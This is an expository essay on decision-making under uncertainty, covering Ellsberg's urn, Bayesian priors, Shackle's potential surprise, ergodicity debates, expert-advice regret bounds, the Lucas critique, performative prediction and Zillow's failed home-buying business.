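A well-known answer to Lindley's challenge is to reject the second axiom, the sure-thing principle. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the American military think tank RAND, described choices in which many reasonable people break Savage's axioms and don't wish to follow them.

Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

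| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

The most common answers were A over B, and D over C. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Choosing A over B implies r > b, but choosing D over C implies b + y > r + y, and so b > r, and no probabilities satisfy both. A dislike of risk can't explain the choices either, since all the bets have the same two possible results and anyone who wants the $100 should take the bet more likely to pay it.

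A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $100 in both turns A into C and B into D. The sure-thing principle, which fails here, implies that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Ellsberg put these bets to colleagues as hypothetical questions and gave them time to reconsider. Among the economists, Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully broke them. Savage broke them too. Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from choices that broke the axioms, although the choices were "deliberate and orderly". Laboratory studies in the 1960s and 1970s found the same pattern in many other people.

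These choices show that Friedman's "as if" claim does not describe everyone. Whether they are irrational is a separate question, because Savage offered his axioms as a standard of consistency, comparable to logic, and people's mistakes in logic don't discredit it. Deliberate refusals to follow the axioms are harder to dismiss as mistakes, particularly since Savage himself was among those refusing.

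The decision theorist Howard Raiffa still tried to show that they were mistakes. Suppose one gamble uses a fair coin to choose between A and D, and another uses it to choose between B and C. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should presumably prefer the first gamble. But the two are equally good, because each has a 50% chance of paying out whichever color is drawn. If the ball is red, for example, A and C win while B and D lose.

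Ellsberg replied that mixing the bets either changed the problem or failed to make Raiffa's preferred answer compelling. His first point has some force. In the second gamble, the coin removes the effect of the unknown proportions because B wins only on black and C wins on everything else. A founder has no such pair of bets, because building the product pays only if it succeeds and nobody sells insurance against its failure.

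The urn is also a much simpler problem than the founder's. People know all three colours, both possible payments and the range of possible proportions. Ellsberg called this kind of situation ambiguity. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, calls much the same thing Knightian uncertainty. Of the three meanings of "unmeasurable", only thin data applies to the urn. Its contents stay the same, and after 900 draws with replacement, the typical error in the estimated share of black balls would be under two percentage points. We can therefore learn little from Ellsberg's result about changing processes and nothing about open outcomes.

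Dislike of ambiguity is also less general than the early experiments suggested. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used a similar urn, with 10 red balls and 20 that were black or white, and looked for the share of red balls at which people became indifferent between the known and unknown bets. That share is one third for someone who treats black and white as equally likely, and somewhat lower for someone who dislikes ambiguity. They found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon.

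Suspicion of the experimenter may explain some of it. *On ambiguity*, by the economics writer Chris Dillow (2026), describes an argument by Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger that people in Ellsberg's experiment dislike betting against someone who knows more than they do. A person who suspects that the experimenter has filled the urn to defeat whichever bet they take could think black unlikely when offered B and yellow unlikely when offered C. These beliefs are consistent because they apply to two different situations.

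Dillow objects that investors eagerly buy newly listed shares from sellers who know more. So people don't always avoid such trades, but those investors may not realise how little they know, so this isn't strong evidence about the urn. He also observes that attitudes to uncertainty vary by person and setting, with many people holding too few shares because the returns are uncertain while others rush into cryptocurrencies. Even so, anyone who prefers A and D after careful thought, and trusts the experimenter, has no single probability for black.

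### A probability worth acting on

Suppose now that two founders do obey Savage's axioms. They are considering the same product, which is worth building if its chance of success is above 10%. Both learn that one of ten comparable products caught on. For a common type of prior, Bayes' rule amounts to adding the real launches to a successes and b failures that the founder imagines beforehand:

probability = (a + successes) / (a + b + launches)

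The first founder starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so a and b are both 1. The second is more pessimistic and sets a = 1 and b = 19, which gives a starting probability of 5%. After the ten launches, the first puts the chance of success at 17% and builds, while the second puts it at 7% and doesn't. Nobody can make a Dutch book against either founder, because each one's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together. Judging whether those probabilities are accurate requires comparing many forecasts with what happened.

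More data would bring the founders' estimates closer. With 80 successes in 1,000 launches, both would put the chance of success at about 8%, and neither would build. This depends on what de Finetti called exchangeability, which means that the order of the results doesn't affect the probabilities. If customers' tastes have changed and recent launches are a better guide than old ones, the formula is wrong for both founders, and 1,000 launches could make them agree on a bad estimate.

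Bayesians can reply that refusing to name a probability doesn't help, because the founder still has to decide whether to build. The product costs 2 million and brings in 20 million if it succeeds, so for a founder who cares only about the expected return, not building makes sense only if the chance of success is no higher than 10%. Bayesian theory can also take account of weak evidence. Suppose the founder thinks the chance is either 5% or 15%, with equal probability, and a market test can reveal which. At 15%, building earns 1 million on average (0.15 × 20 − 2). At 5%, the founder doesn't build and loses only the cost of the test. The test is therefore worth up to 500,000. It would be worth nothing if the founder were already certain that the chance was 10%, although the overall probability of success is 10% in both cases. This partly answers Keynes's question about how the weight of evidence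 should affect a decision.

But the founder needs a basis for the equal probabilities. If w is the probability that the 15% figure is right, the overall chance of success is 5% + 10% × w, so without a test the founder should build only if w is above a half. The founder now has to estimate w instead of the chance of success. Nintil's *Jousting with the Knightian knights*, a blog post on a 2013 paper by Vlad Tarko, argues more generally that every probability depends on background assumptions. A Bayesian can average over several sets of assumptions, but the weights depend on further assumptions.

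Tarko uses this to explain why entrepreneurs see opportunities that others miss, since people with different assumptions reach different probabilities. He thinks it matters less that nobody can list every possible outcome, because a theory of entrepreneurs only has to describe the possibilities they consider. That is reasonable for explaining their choices, but the possibilities they leave out can still harm them.

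According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, de Finetti himself admitted that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters when people sensibly disagree about a probability. The two founders disagree in this way, so a Bayesian program given the same ten launches would recommend building if the first founder had set its prior, and not building if the second had.

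## 1937–1990s: Unique decisions and histories that do not repeat

The two founders disagreed, but they had ten comparable launches to start from. Keynes thought that people making long-term decisions often have no comparable cases. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article answering critics of the book he had published a year earlier, he described roulette as not uncertain, life expectancy as only slightly uncertain, and the weather as moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and how soon a new invention would become obsolete. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters and that there is no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

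This claim is too strong for copper. A century of prices gives a rough idea of how far the price can move in twenty years, although it contains only five separate 20-year periods. The future of the invention is harder to predict because it depends on later inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

People still have to act, and Keynes listed three techniques they use. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies, assume that current prices correctly sum up future prospects, and copy the majority. He thought these conventions had so weak a basis that they could collapse without warning. A rule fitted to recent data also relies on recent conditions as a guide, so it can fail in the same collapses.

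### Crucial decisions

The English economist George Shackle gave a more specific reason why past frequencies don't settle a founder's decision. *Economic Expectations*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, begins with the divisible experiment, a long series of similar trials treated as one whole. Someone who plans to throw a die 6,000 times can expect about 1,000 sixes, give or take 30 or so. A founder who could launch the same product thousands of times in the same conditions could use a table of past launches in the same way. But tastes, taxes and technology change before anyone can do that, so the table offers only "a tipster's suggestion" of which option looks most promising.

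Some decisions also cannot be repeated because making them changes the situation. Shackle called a decision crucial if it destroys the conditions under which the person made it. Once the founder launches, rivals can see the product and copy it, customers form an opinion of it, and the 2 million has been spent. A second launch would be a different decision in a different market. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) describes how a new business sets off responses that remove some possibilities and create others.

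This is a matter of degree, since even one more car insurance policy changes the market very slightly. It also depends on who is deciding. A launch may be crucial for the founder but routine for a bank that lends to hundreds of founders.

### Potential surprise

Shackle proposed a replacement for probability in his book *Expectation in Economics* (1949). Earl and Littleboy explain in *Potential Surprise and Choice* (2014) that he rejected both using probabilities as weights and adding up scores for outcomes that exclude one another. His own measure, potential surprise, is how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. Zero means the person sees no obstacle to the outcome, and the maximum means they think it impossible.

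Suppose the founder has listed three outcomes and then thinks of a fourth, that a large company might give away a similar product.

| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before (0 to 10) | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big success | 10% | 8% | 4 | 4 |
| Modest success | 20% | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Too few customers | 70% | 56% | 0 | 0 |
| Free rival product | Not listed | 20% | Not listed | 2 |

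For Shackle, a list of possible outcomes comes from imagination and is never complete. Giving a new outcome some probability means taking it from the others, because probabilities have to add up to 100%. Surprise scores have no fixed total, so the old ones can stay as they were.

Derbyshire recommends the measure to risk analysts for this reason. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick suggested adding a catch-all category for scenarios an analysis leaves out. Nobody knows what probability to give that category, and analysts may well give it too little. With Shackle's measure, the founder can record that an unlisted outcome would be no surprise.

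That records ignorance honestly, but it doesn't help much with the decision. In the table, modest success and too few customers both score zero, although the founder thinks the second is more than three times as likely. The founder needs to know whether the chance of success is above 10%, and surprise scores leave out the relevant information. Shackle's method for choosing compares one attractive outcome with one unattractive one, each of which holds the person's attention because it is important and not too surprising. An unlisted outcome can't be either one, because its value is unknown.

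Shackle also held that knowledge means certainty. This is hard to reconcile with his own measure, since a person who ranks outcomes by surprise must know something about what can happen without being certain of it.

### Ergodicity

The American post-Keynesian economist Paul Davidson began putting the argument into statistical terms in the early 1980s. Post-Keynesians give Keynes's uncertainty a central place in economics. In *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?* (2012), Davidson argues that mainstream economists assume the economy is ergodic, which lets them treat past data as a reliable sample of the future. He thinks this assumption is false for many important matters because people's decisions create the future, so past data cannot reveal future probabilities.

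A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. If x_t is the state of the process in period t, and f is anything that someone can measure from it, such as a firm's profit, then with probability 1

lim (T→∞) (1/T) Σ f(x_t) = E[f(x)]

The sum runs from period 1 to period T. The left side follows a single history forever, and the right side averages over every possible history. The full definition applies the same condition to patterns that span several periods.

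Stationarity is a different property. A process is stationary if the probabilities for any stretch of it are the same whenever the stretch begins. The two properties can come apart:

| Process | Stationary? | Does every history settle on the same average? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tosses a fair coin for ever | Yes | Yes |
| Someone picks one of two coins at random, with a 30% or 70% chance of heads, and tosses that coin for ever | Yes | No |
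| A new shop starts with no customers and builds up to a steady flow | No | Yes |
| Someone keeps a running total of heads minus tails | No | No |

Davidson says that a process must be stationary to be ergodic. This is true by definition in many textbooks, which define ergodicity only for stationary processes. It is false under looser definitions, and Rosser (2015) observes in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty* that a non-stationary series may be ergodic. Everyone agrees that a stationary process can be non-ergodic, as the two coins show.

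### An urn that remembers

The urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how a simple, fixed rule can produce a non-ergodic process. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever.

Two payment apps in a new town might compete in the same way. Each starts with one user, and each newcomer picks an existing user at random and installs the same app. If r of the first n newcomers chose app A, the next one chooses it with probability

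(1 + r) / (2 + n)

The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either app. If that person chooses A, the second chooses it with probability 2/3. The chance that both choose A is therefore 1/3, as is the chance that both choose B, which leaves 1/3 for one each. For any number of newcomers, every possible split is equally likely. A's share in each town settles in the long run, but it may settle at 13% in one town and 80% in another. The average over many towns is 50%.

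Davies (2002), in *Two Cheers for This Year's Nobel Prize*, praises Davidson for taking such processes seriously and says that most processes with positive feedback are non-ergodic. But the urn also shows that Davidson's conclusion doesn't follow from non-ergodicity alone, because a town's past data can still predict its future very well. If 800 of the first 1,000 newcomers chose A, the next will choose it with a probability of about 80%, and there is a 95% chance that A's final share will be within about 2.5 percentage points of that.

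Data from this town are almost useless for predicting the next one, where A is equally likely to end up with any share. A rule that learned from this town that people prefer A by four to one would be badly wrong about a launch elsewhere.

Early decisions in such a market are also crucial in Shackle's sense. If A's owner recruits eight extra users before the first newcomer arrives, A's expected final share rises from 50% to 90%. Recruiting eight after the first 1,000 newcomers raises it only from 79.9% to 80.1%.

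### A bet that grows on average

The physicist Ole Peters uses "ergodicity" for a different problem. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) discusses a bet on a fair coin that multiplies a player's entire wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. On average, one round multiplies wealth by 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5%.

A player who starts with 100 and plays two rounds is equally likely to end with 225, 90, 90 or 36. The average is 110.25, but three of the four results are losses. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player's wealth is multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.95, each round.

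| Rounds | Average wealth over all players | Wealth of the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

After 100 rounds, about 14% of players are ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average. Anyone who keeps playing will eventually lose almost everything.

Davidson and Peters use the same mathematics for different purposes. Davidson uses it to argue that nobody can know the probabilities. Peters's bet has known probabilities, so it involves only risk, and the mistake is to maximise the wrong average. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) identifies a better one, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. This change is ergodic, so its expected value describes what happens to one player over time. A player maximises that expected value by staking only a quarter of their wealth in each round, and typically grows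 richer by about 0.6% a round.

This doesn't refute expected utility theory. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) explains that a person whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would make the same choices. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, notes that Peters evaluates a single gamble as if the person would repeat it forever. That makes sense for an investor who reinvests every month, but it is less clear why someone who will bet once should care about a growth rate over thousands of rounds. Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, treats gambles like this as "small world" problems in Savage's sense, unlike the decisions that businesses and governments face.

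### Pooling histories

If one history isn't enough, an analyst can collect many. A payments company with data on 1,000 towns would see that A's share varies from almost nothing to almost everything, and could plan its next launch accordingly. Davidson rejects this solution too, writing in *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics* (Institute for New Economic Thinking) that in a non-ergodic system neither time series nor cross-sectional data can provide reliable estimates of future probabilities. He is right if something, such as a new law on payments, is about to change every town at once, but wrong about non-ergodic processes in general.

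Pooling requires enough separate histories. Ten towns provide only ten final shares, even if each town has 100,000 users. Start-ups founded in the same year go through the same recessions, so their histories are not fully separate, and the world economy has only one history.

The analyst also faces Knight's difficulty of choosing which cases belong together, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose the founder, who needs a chance of success above 10%, finds these records:

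| Reference class | Launches | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new consumer products | 5,000 | 400 | 8% |
| Products by founders who have succeeded before | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Products in the same market | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Products in the same market by founders who have succeeded before | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Two of the classes favour building and two don't. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The class with three launches is too small to give reliable statistics. Neither "founders who have succeeded before" nor "the same market" is narrower than the other, so his advice doesn't determine which class to use.

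Critics of Shackle can reply that every case is unique under some description. No two drivers have the same age, car, address and driving history, yet insurers predict claims well. Uniqueness alone therefore does not make a case unpredictable, since the differences matter only if they affect the outcome. With enough data, researchers can test whether they do, for example by training a rule with and without a founder's track record and comparing its predictions on new cases. A learned rule can also combine evidence from several overlapping classes of cases.

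A learned decision rule can't use past cases to estimate the effect of a feature that none of them had. If a founder's product is the first that customers can operate by thought alone, there is no record of whether that matters. Someone has to assume that it doesn't, or estimate its effect from other knowledge. Machine learning researchers would call this a gap in the training data. Shackle's account suggests that entrepreneurs' decisions will have such gaps, because founders often try to build what nobody has built before.

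### Is non-ergodicity a fact about the world?

Post-Keynesians disagree about whether Davidson correctly identified the source of uncertainty. O'Donnell (2014), in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, argues that uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge and abilities, and that people could never find out whether reality is ergodic. Ergodicity is defined over an infinitely long history, but people can observe only a finite one.

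Davidson replied that astronomers haven't observed an infinite history either, yet they predict eclipses to the minute. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, reports this exchange and notes that O'Donnell had restricted his claim to economics. The eclipse example shows that people can trust a process without an infinite record if they have a well-tested theory of how it works, which economists rarely have.

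The payment app example partly supports O'Donnell's argument. An analyst who sees newcomers' choices in only one town can't tell whether A's 80% share reflects a better product or early luck. Both explanations fit the record equally well, however long it gets. The towns may really be non-ergodic, but to find out, the analyst needs either a second town or an understanding of why people choose the app. Rosser concludes that Keynes's uncertainty depends on both the world and people's knowledge of it.

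Davidson's claim was also narrower than his critics sometimes assumed. In *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* (1991), he separated routine decisions, to which probability may apply, from crucial ones. His *Rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique* (2015) adds that Keynes needed only some decisions, such as long-term investment, to be non-ergodic, not all economic activity. For those decisions, Davidson's case depends more on the argument that people's actions change the future than on the definition of ergodicity.

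### Learning without probabilities

Learning theory has a good answer to Davidson's broader worry, because some methods assume nothing about the process. Computer scientists developed them in the 1990s under the name "prediction with expert advice". Suppose a bank has N fraud filters, the "experts", and must decide which to follow for each of T payments. Each filter's loss on a payment is between 0 and 1. The bank's regret is its total loss minus that of the filter with the lowest total loss over all T payments.

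The bank gives each filter a weight of e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a positive number that controls how quickly the bank reacts. It then picks a filter at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The bank's expected regret satisfies

regret ≤ √( (T/2) ln N )

The proof uses the sum of the weights, which starts at N and can't end below e^(−ηL*), where L* is the total loss of the best filter. By another of Hoeffding's results, a round in which the bank's expected loss is ℓ multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Over T rounds, these facts imply a regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimizes this expression and yields the bound.

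With ten filters, the guarantee is:

| Rounds | Largest possible total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 107 | 0.011 |

If the most the bank can lose on a payment is 100 kroner, its average loss over 10,000 payments will be at most 1.07 kroner per payment higher than the best filter's. This holds even if thieves change their methods every day or invent a fraud that nobody had listed, as long as no payment loses more than 100 kroner. So learning does not require a measurable probability when decisions repeat and no single loss is too large.

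The guarantee is only relative to the best filter, though, so if all ten are useless against a new fraud, the bank does about as badly as the best of them. The bank must also find out how every filter would have performed, including those it didn't follow, whereas a founder never learns what an unbuilt product would have earned. Some versions work for people who see only the results of their own choices, but they need more rounds. The comparison also becomes harder to interpret if the bank's choice of filter changes what the thieves do next.

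For one round, the bound on regret is 1.07, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1. All the weights are equal before the first payment, so the method picks a filter at random.

### One irreversible choice

A founder who can launch only once is in the same position as the bank before its first payment. Data from other launches can help only if the founder assumes those launches are comparable, and the regret bound can't remove the need for that assumption.

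Even a rule learned from good data may not suit the person who follows it. Suppose a product like the founder's really does have a 15% chance of success. A fund that finances 1,000 independent products of this kind spends 2 billion, expects to bring in 3 billion, and is almost certain to make a profit. Each founder has an 85% chance of losing 2 million. Under a rule that maximises average returns, every founder would build, which would benefit the fund but could ruin a founder who has borrowed the money.

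The founder may be able to make the choice less irreversible. Davidson quotes Savage's alternative to looking before you leap, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and links it to Keynes's explanation that people hold money that earns nothing because it lets them postpone a commitment. The founder could spend 100,000 on a trial in one town and keep the other 1.9 million. The trial would provide some evidence and leave enough money to act on it, unless rivals learned from it what to copy. If they would, or if the product needs a factory that nobody else would buy, the founder has to commit the money based on a judgment about which past cases resemble this one, with no second chance to correct it.

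## 1976 onwards: Rules that change the behaviour they were learned from

A founder's launch changes a market once, but a government or large company can keep changing how people behave for as long as it applies the same rule. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such changes in behaviour made the big statistical models of his day useless for comparing economic policies, even when the models forecast well. He credited the basic idea to Knight.

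### The Lucas critique

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be lower when prices rise quickly. Many models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. A simple equation shows the mistake:

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

Here u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and u* is the unemployment rate when those expectations are correct. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of their own product rise can't tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more.

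Suppose u* is 5%, a is 0.5, and inflation has varied unpredictably around an average of 2%, which is what people expect. Unemployment is then 4% in a year with 4% inflation and 6% in a year with none. An analyst who fits a line to these years gets u = 6 − 0.5π, which matches all of them. The government asks what would happen if it raised inflation to 6% and kept it there, and the analyst predicts that unemployment would fall to 3%.

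| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Analyst's forecast of unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Second year | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Third year | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The forecast is right for a year and then fails. The 6 in the analyst's line was u* plus half of expected inflation, which depended on the old policy. By the third year, the line has become u = 8 − 0.5π.

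The slope can change too. If surprises in the general price level vary as much as the relative prices of different products, Lucas's sellers attribute half of an unexpected price rise to their own product. If erratic policy triples the variance of those surprises, they attribute only a quarter of the rise to their own product, so the same surprise changes output half as much.

Lucas argued that the numbers economists estimate from past behaviour depend on the policy in force at the time. Ignoring this can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how far a tax credit for new equipment raises investment, treating each change in the credit as permanent. Using a simple model, Lucas calculated that a credit lasting a year on average, after an average of five years without one, could have about 4.5 times that effect, because firms would hurry to buy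 before it ended.

Lucas accepted that econometric models forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors, which works while behaviour drifts slowly, but such corrections can't show what would happen under an untried policy.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in 1975, now called Goodhart's law. A measure stops being a good guide once people treat it as a target. Suppose a lender finds that people who have stayed at one address for three years repay more reliably, and starts to favour them. Some applicants will then keep giving their parents' address after moving out. These applicants have a reason to change the measure itself, whereas people in the inflation example adjust only to avoid being wrong about prices.

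### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a customer it thinks likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single fixed distribution of ordinary learning theory with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone uses a rule with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of that rule on a case z, its performative risk is

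PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk, taking into account how each rule changes the data. A stable rule is the best rule for the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data gives the same rule again:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

The two can be far apart. Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate θ for a group of similar borrowers and uses it to set their interest rate. The share who then default is 4% + 0.5θ. If the bank first predicts 4%, 6% default. It retrains and predicts 6%, but 7% default. It then predicts 7%, and 7.5% default. The predictions approach 8%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

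If the loss is the squared error for each borrower (counting default as 1 and repayment as 0), the performative risk is 0.04 + 0.42θ. It is 0.074 at the stable prediction of 8% and reaches its minimum of 0.04 at a prediction of 0%, even though 4% of borrowers still default. The lower prediction is less accurate about the group's default rate, but it reduces defaults and therefore the overall error. A bank that only checks whether its forecasts come true will settle at 8% and have no reason to change its prediction.

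Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable rule if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change in response to the rule, so moving the rule by a distance d moves the distribution by at most εd. The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best rule. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the rule changes a little.

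The proof compares two rules a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd, and retraining produces rules at most (βε/γ)d apart. If βε/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the rules closer together, so they converge to a single stable rule. In the bank example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the remaining distance. If borrowers were more sensitive, with a default rate of 4% + 1.2θ, the predictions would rise from 4% to 9%, 15% and 21%, and reach 100% at the ninth retraining.

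Some policies have no stable version. Suppose the government in the inflation example still wants 3% unemployment and re-estimates its line every year, and people correctly anticipate what it will do. Unemployment stays at 5%, and the inflation rate the government thinks it needs rises by 4 points with each new estimate, from 6% to 10% to 14% and so on.

Later work has extended the theorem and found limits to it. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from several past versions of a rule, not only the latest, can converge faster and on a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks because many parameter settings give the same predictions.

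When decisions depend on a cut-off, there may be no stable rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with an optimal rule but no stable one. A traffic forecast could work this way. Suppose all drivers avoid a bridge when the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%, and all use it otherwise. A forecast of 90% then leaves the bridge empty, a forecast of 10% jams it, and retraining switches between the two extremes for ever. Even where a stable rule exists, it may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once βε/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable rule is as hard as a class of problems that includes computing equilibria in games. Most researchers expect no fast general method for these problems.

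This theory explains one cause of distribution shift and when retraining will cope with it. It does not draw on Knight, who would have questioned its assumption that D(θ) stays fixed over time, so that the same rule must produce the same distribution whenever it is used.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, had long published automatic estimates of home values, called Zestimates. In 2018 it began using its algorithm to buy homes, make light repairs and resell them, under the name Zillow Offers. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors to expect up to $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years (Lambert, 2022, *Zillow’s $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*).

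The plan depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, well enough to keep the average result within 2 percentage points of break-even. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow Group said its margin had been 5.76% in the second quarter and that it expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The same day, Zillow Group (2021) announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes in the next quarter. Its homes division lost $881 million before tax that year.

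One cause was a market shift. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, said that the company's forecasts hadn't kept up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021. Zillow decided to buy faster, and then price growth slowed sharply. Prices were still generally rising, but more slowly than Zillow's offers assumed. This is concept shift, since a house with the same features now sold for less than the old relation between features and price implied.

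Pooling many homes couldn't help with this. Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) reports that Zillow bought about 15,000 homes in nine months. If it had typically misjudged each home by 10%, and independently, its average error would have been under 0.1%. A swing of 11 to 13 points between two quarters must have come mostly from errors that many homes shared.

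The other cause, sellers' selection against the algorithm, could have produced losses even if Zillow had forecast the market perfectly. Suppose 200 homes look identical to the algorithm, but 100 are worth $320,000 and the other 100 are worth $280,000 because of damp, noise or bad neighbours. The owners know which kind they have. Zillow offers $290,000 for each, a little below the correct average of $300,000.

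| Market | Better homes sold to Zillow | Worse homes sold to Zillow | Average value | Result per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a normal sale takes months | 40 | 80 | $293,300 | +$3,300 |
| Hot: a normal sale takes weeks | 5 | 80 | $282,400 | −$7,600 |

In the hot market, owners of the better homes no longer need to give up $30,000 for a quick sale. The profit turns into a loss even though no home has changed in value and the algorithm's average valuation is still right. Testing the algorithm on past sales wouldn't reveal the problem, because the sellers in those sales weren't choosing whether to accept its offers.

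Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, built a model of this kind of selection and fitted it to data on companies like Zillow. They simulated a market in which homes typically sell in about 30 days. Around 80% of the homes that the simulated company bought after rating them good were of low quality. Zillow faced similar conditions in June 2021, when homes in 67% of American metropolitan areas typically found a buyer in under 30 days, compared with 5% a year earlier. In a 2022 revision, Buchak and colleagues argue that companies should have bought fewer homes in such a market. Zillow's rivals seem to have cut back in late 2021, while Zillow had kept expanding.

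A market shift lowers the resale price of every similar home in an area, while selection lowers only the value of the homes Zillow bought, relative to similar-looking homes that other people sold in the same weeks. Zillow's published results don't include that comparison, so readers can't tell from them how much of the loss each cause explains. The size and speed of the swing suggest that the price forecast mattered more.

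Managers' decisions also contributed to the losses. Anonymous employees described "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with Opendoor, a larger home buyer, by making higher offers. One said Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, whereas Barton told investors that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted. The two figures probably cover different groups. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger 2021), Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, said Zillow had started to bid more than its own model predicted for standard homes. To that extent, the losses came from people overriding a learned rule.

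Zillow's estimates may also have affected the prices they were meant to predict. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models a market in which buyers and sellers rely on published estimates. Sale prices then move towards those estimates, so the algorithm's errors look smaller than they are. That could make a company too confident in its figures. Knight's manufacturer had to estimate both a result and how far to trust that estimate, and Zillow got both wrong. Barton said Zillow's errors had been far more volatile than the company had thought possible, and that it would be naive to expect no more surprises.

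### Modelling the response

The usual reply to Lucas is that economists should model how people respond to policy. If an analyst knows that u* is 5%, that a is 0.5, and that people come to expect whatever inflation the government aims for, they can predict the third year's 5% unemployment before the policy starts. Economists call such a model structural. It starts from people's aims and constraints, which should stay the same when the policy changes. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, an early attempt, simulated policies in two existing models of the American economy, letting expectations respond to each policy.

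Lucas favoured this approach, but only for policies that follow a rule people know and understand. He thought no conceivable model could predict how people would respond to a government that acts without any announced pattern. Outsiders can predict what people will do only if both have much the same expectations about the future, so he concluded that policymakers should tell citizens what they plan to do. A central bank can do this by publishing its rule, but a founder who did the same with rivals would give away the plan.

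Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that, even for governments, the structural approach is open to Lucas's own criticism. If a government can change its rule, rational people will have allowed for that possibility all along. A model in which they treat first the old rule and then the new one as permanent gets their expectations wrong both times.

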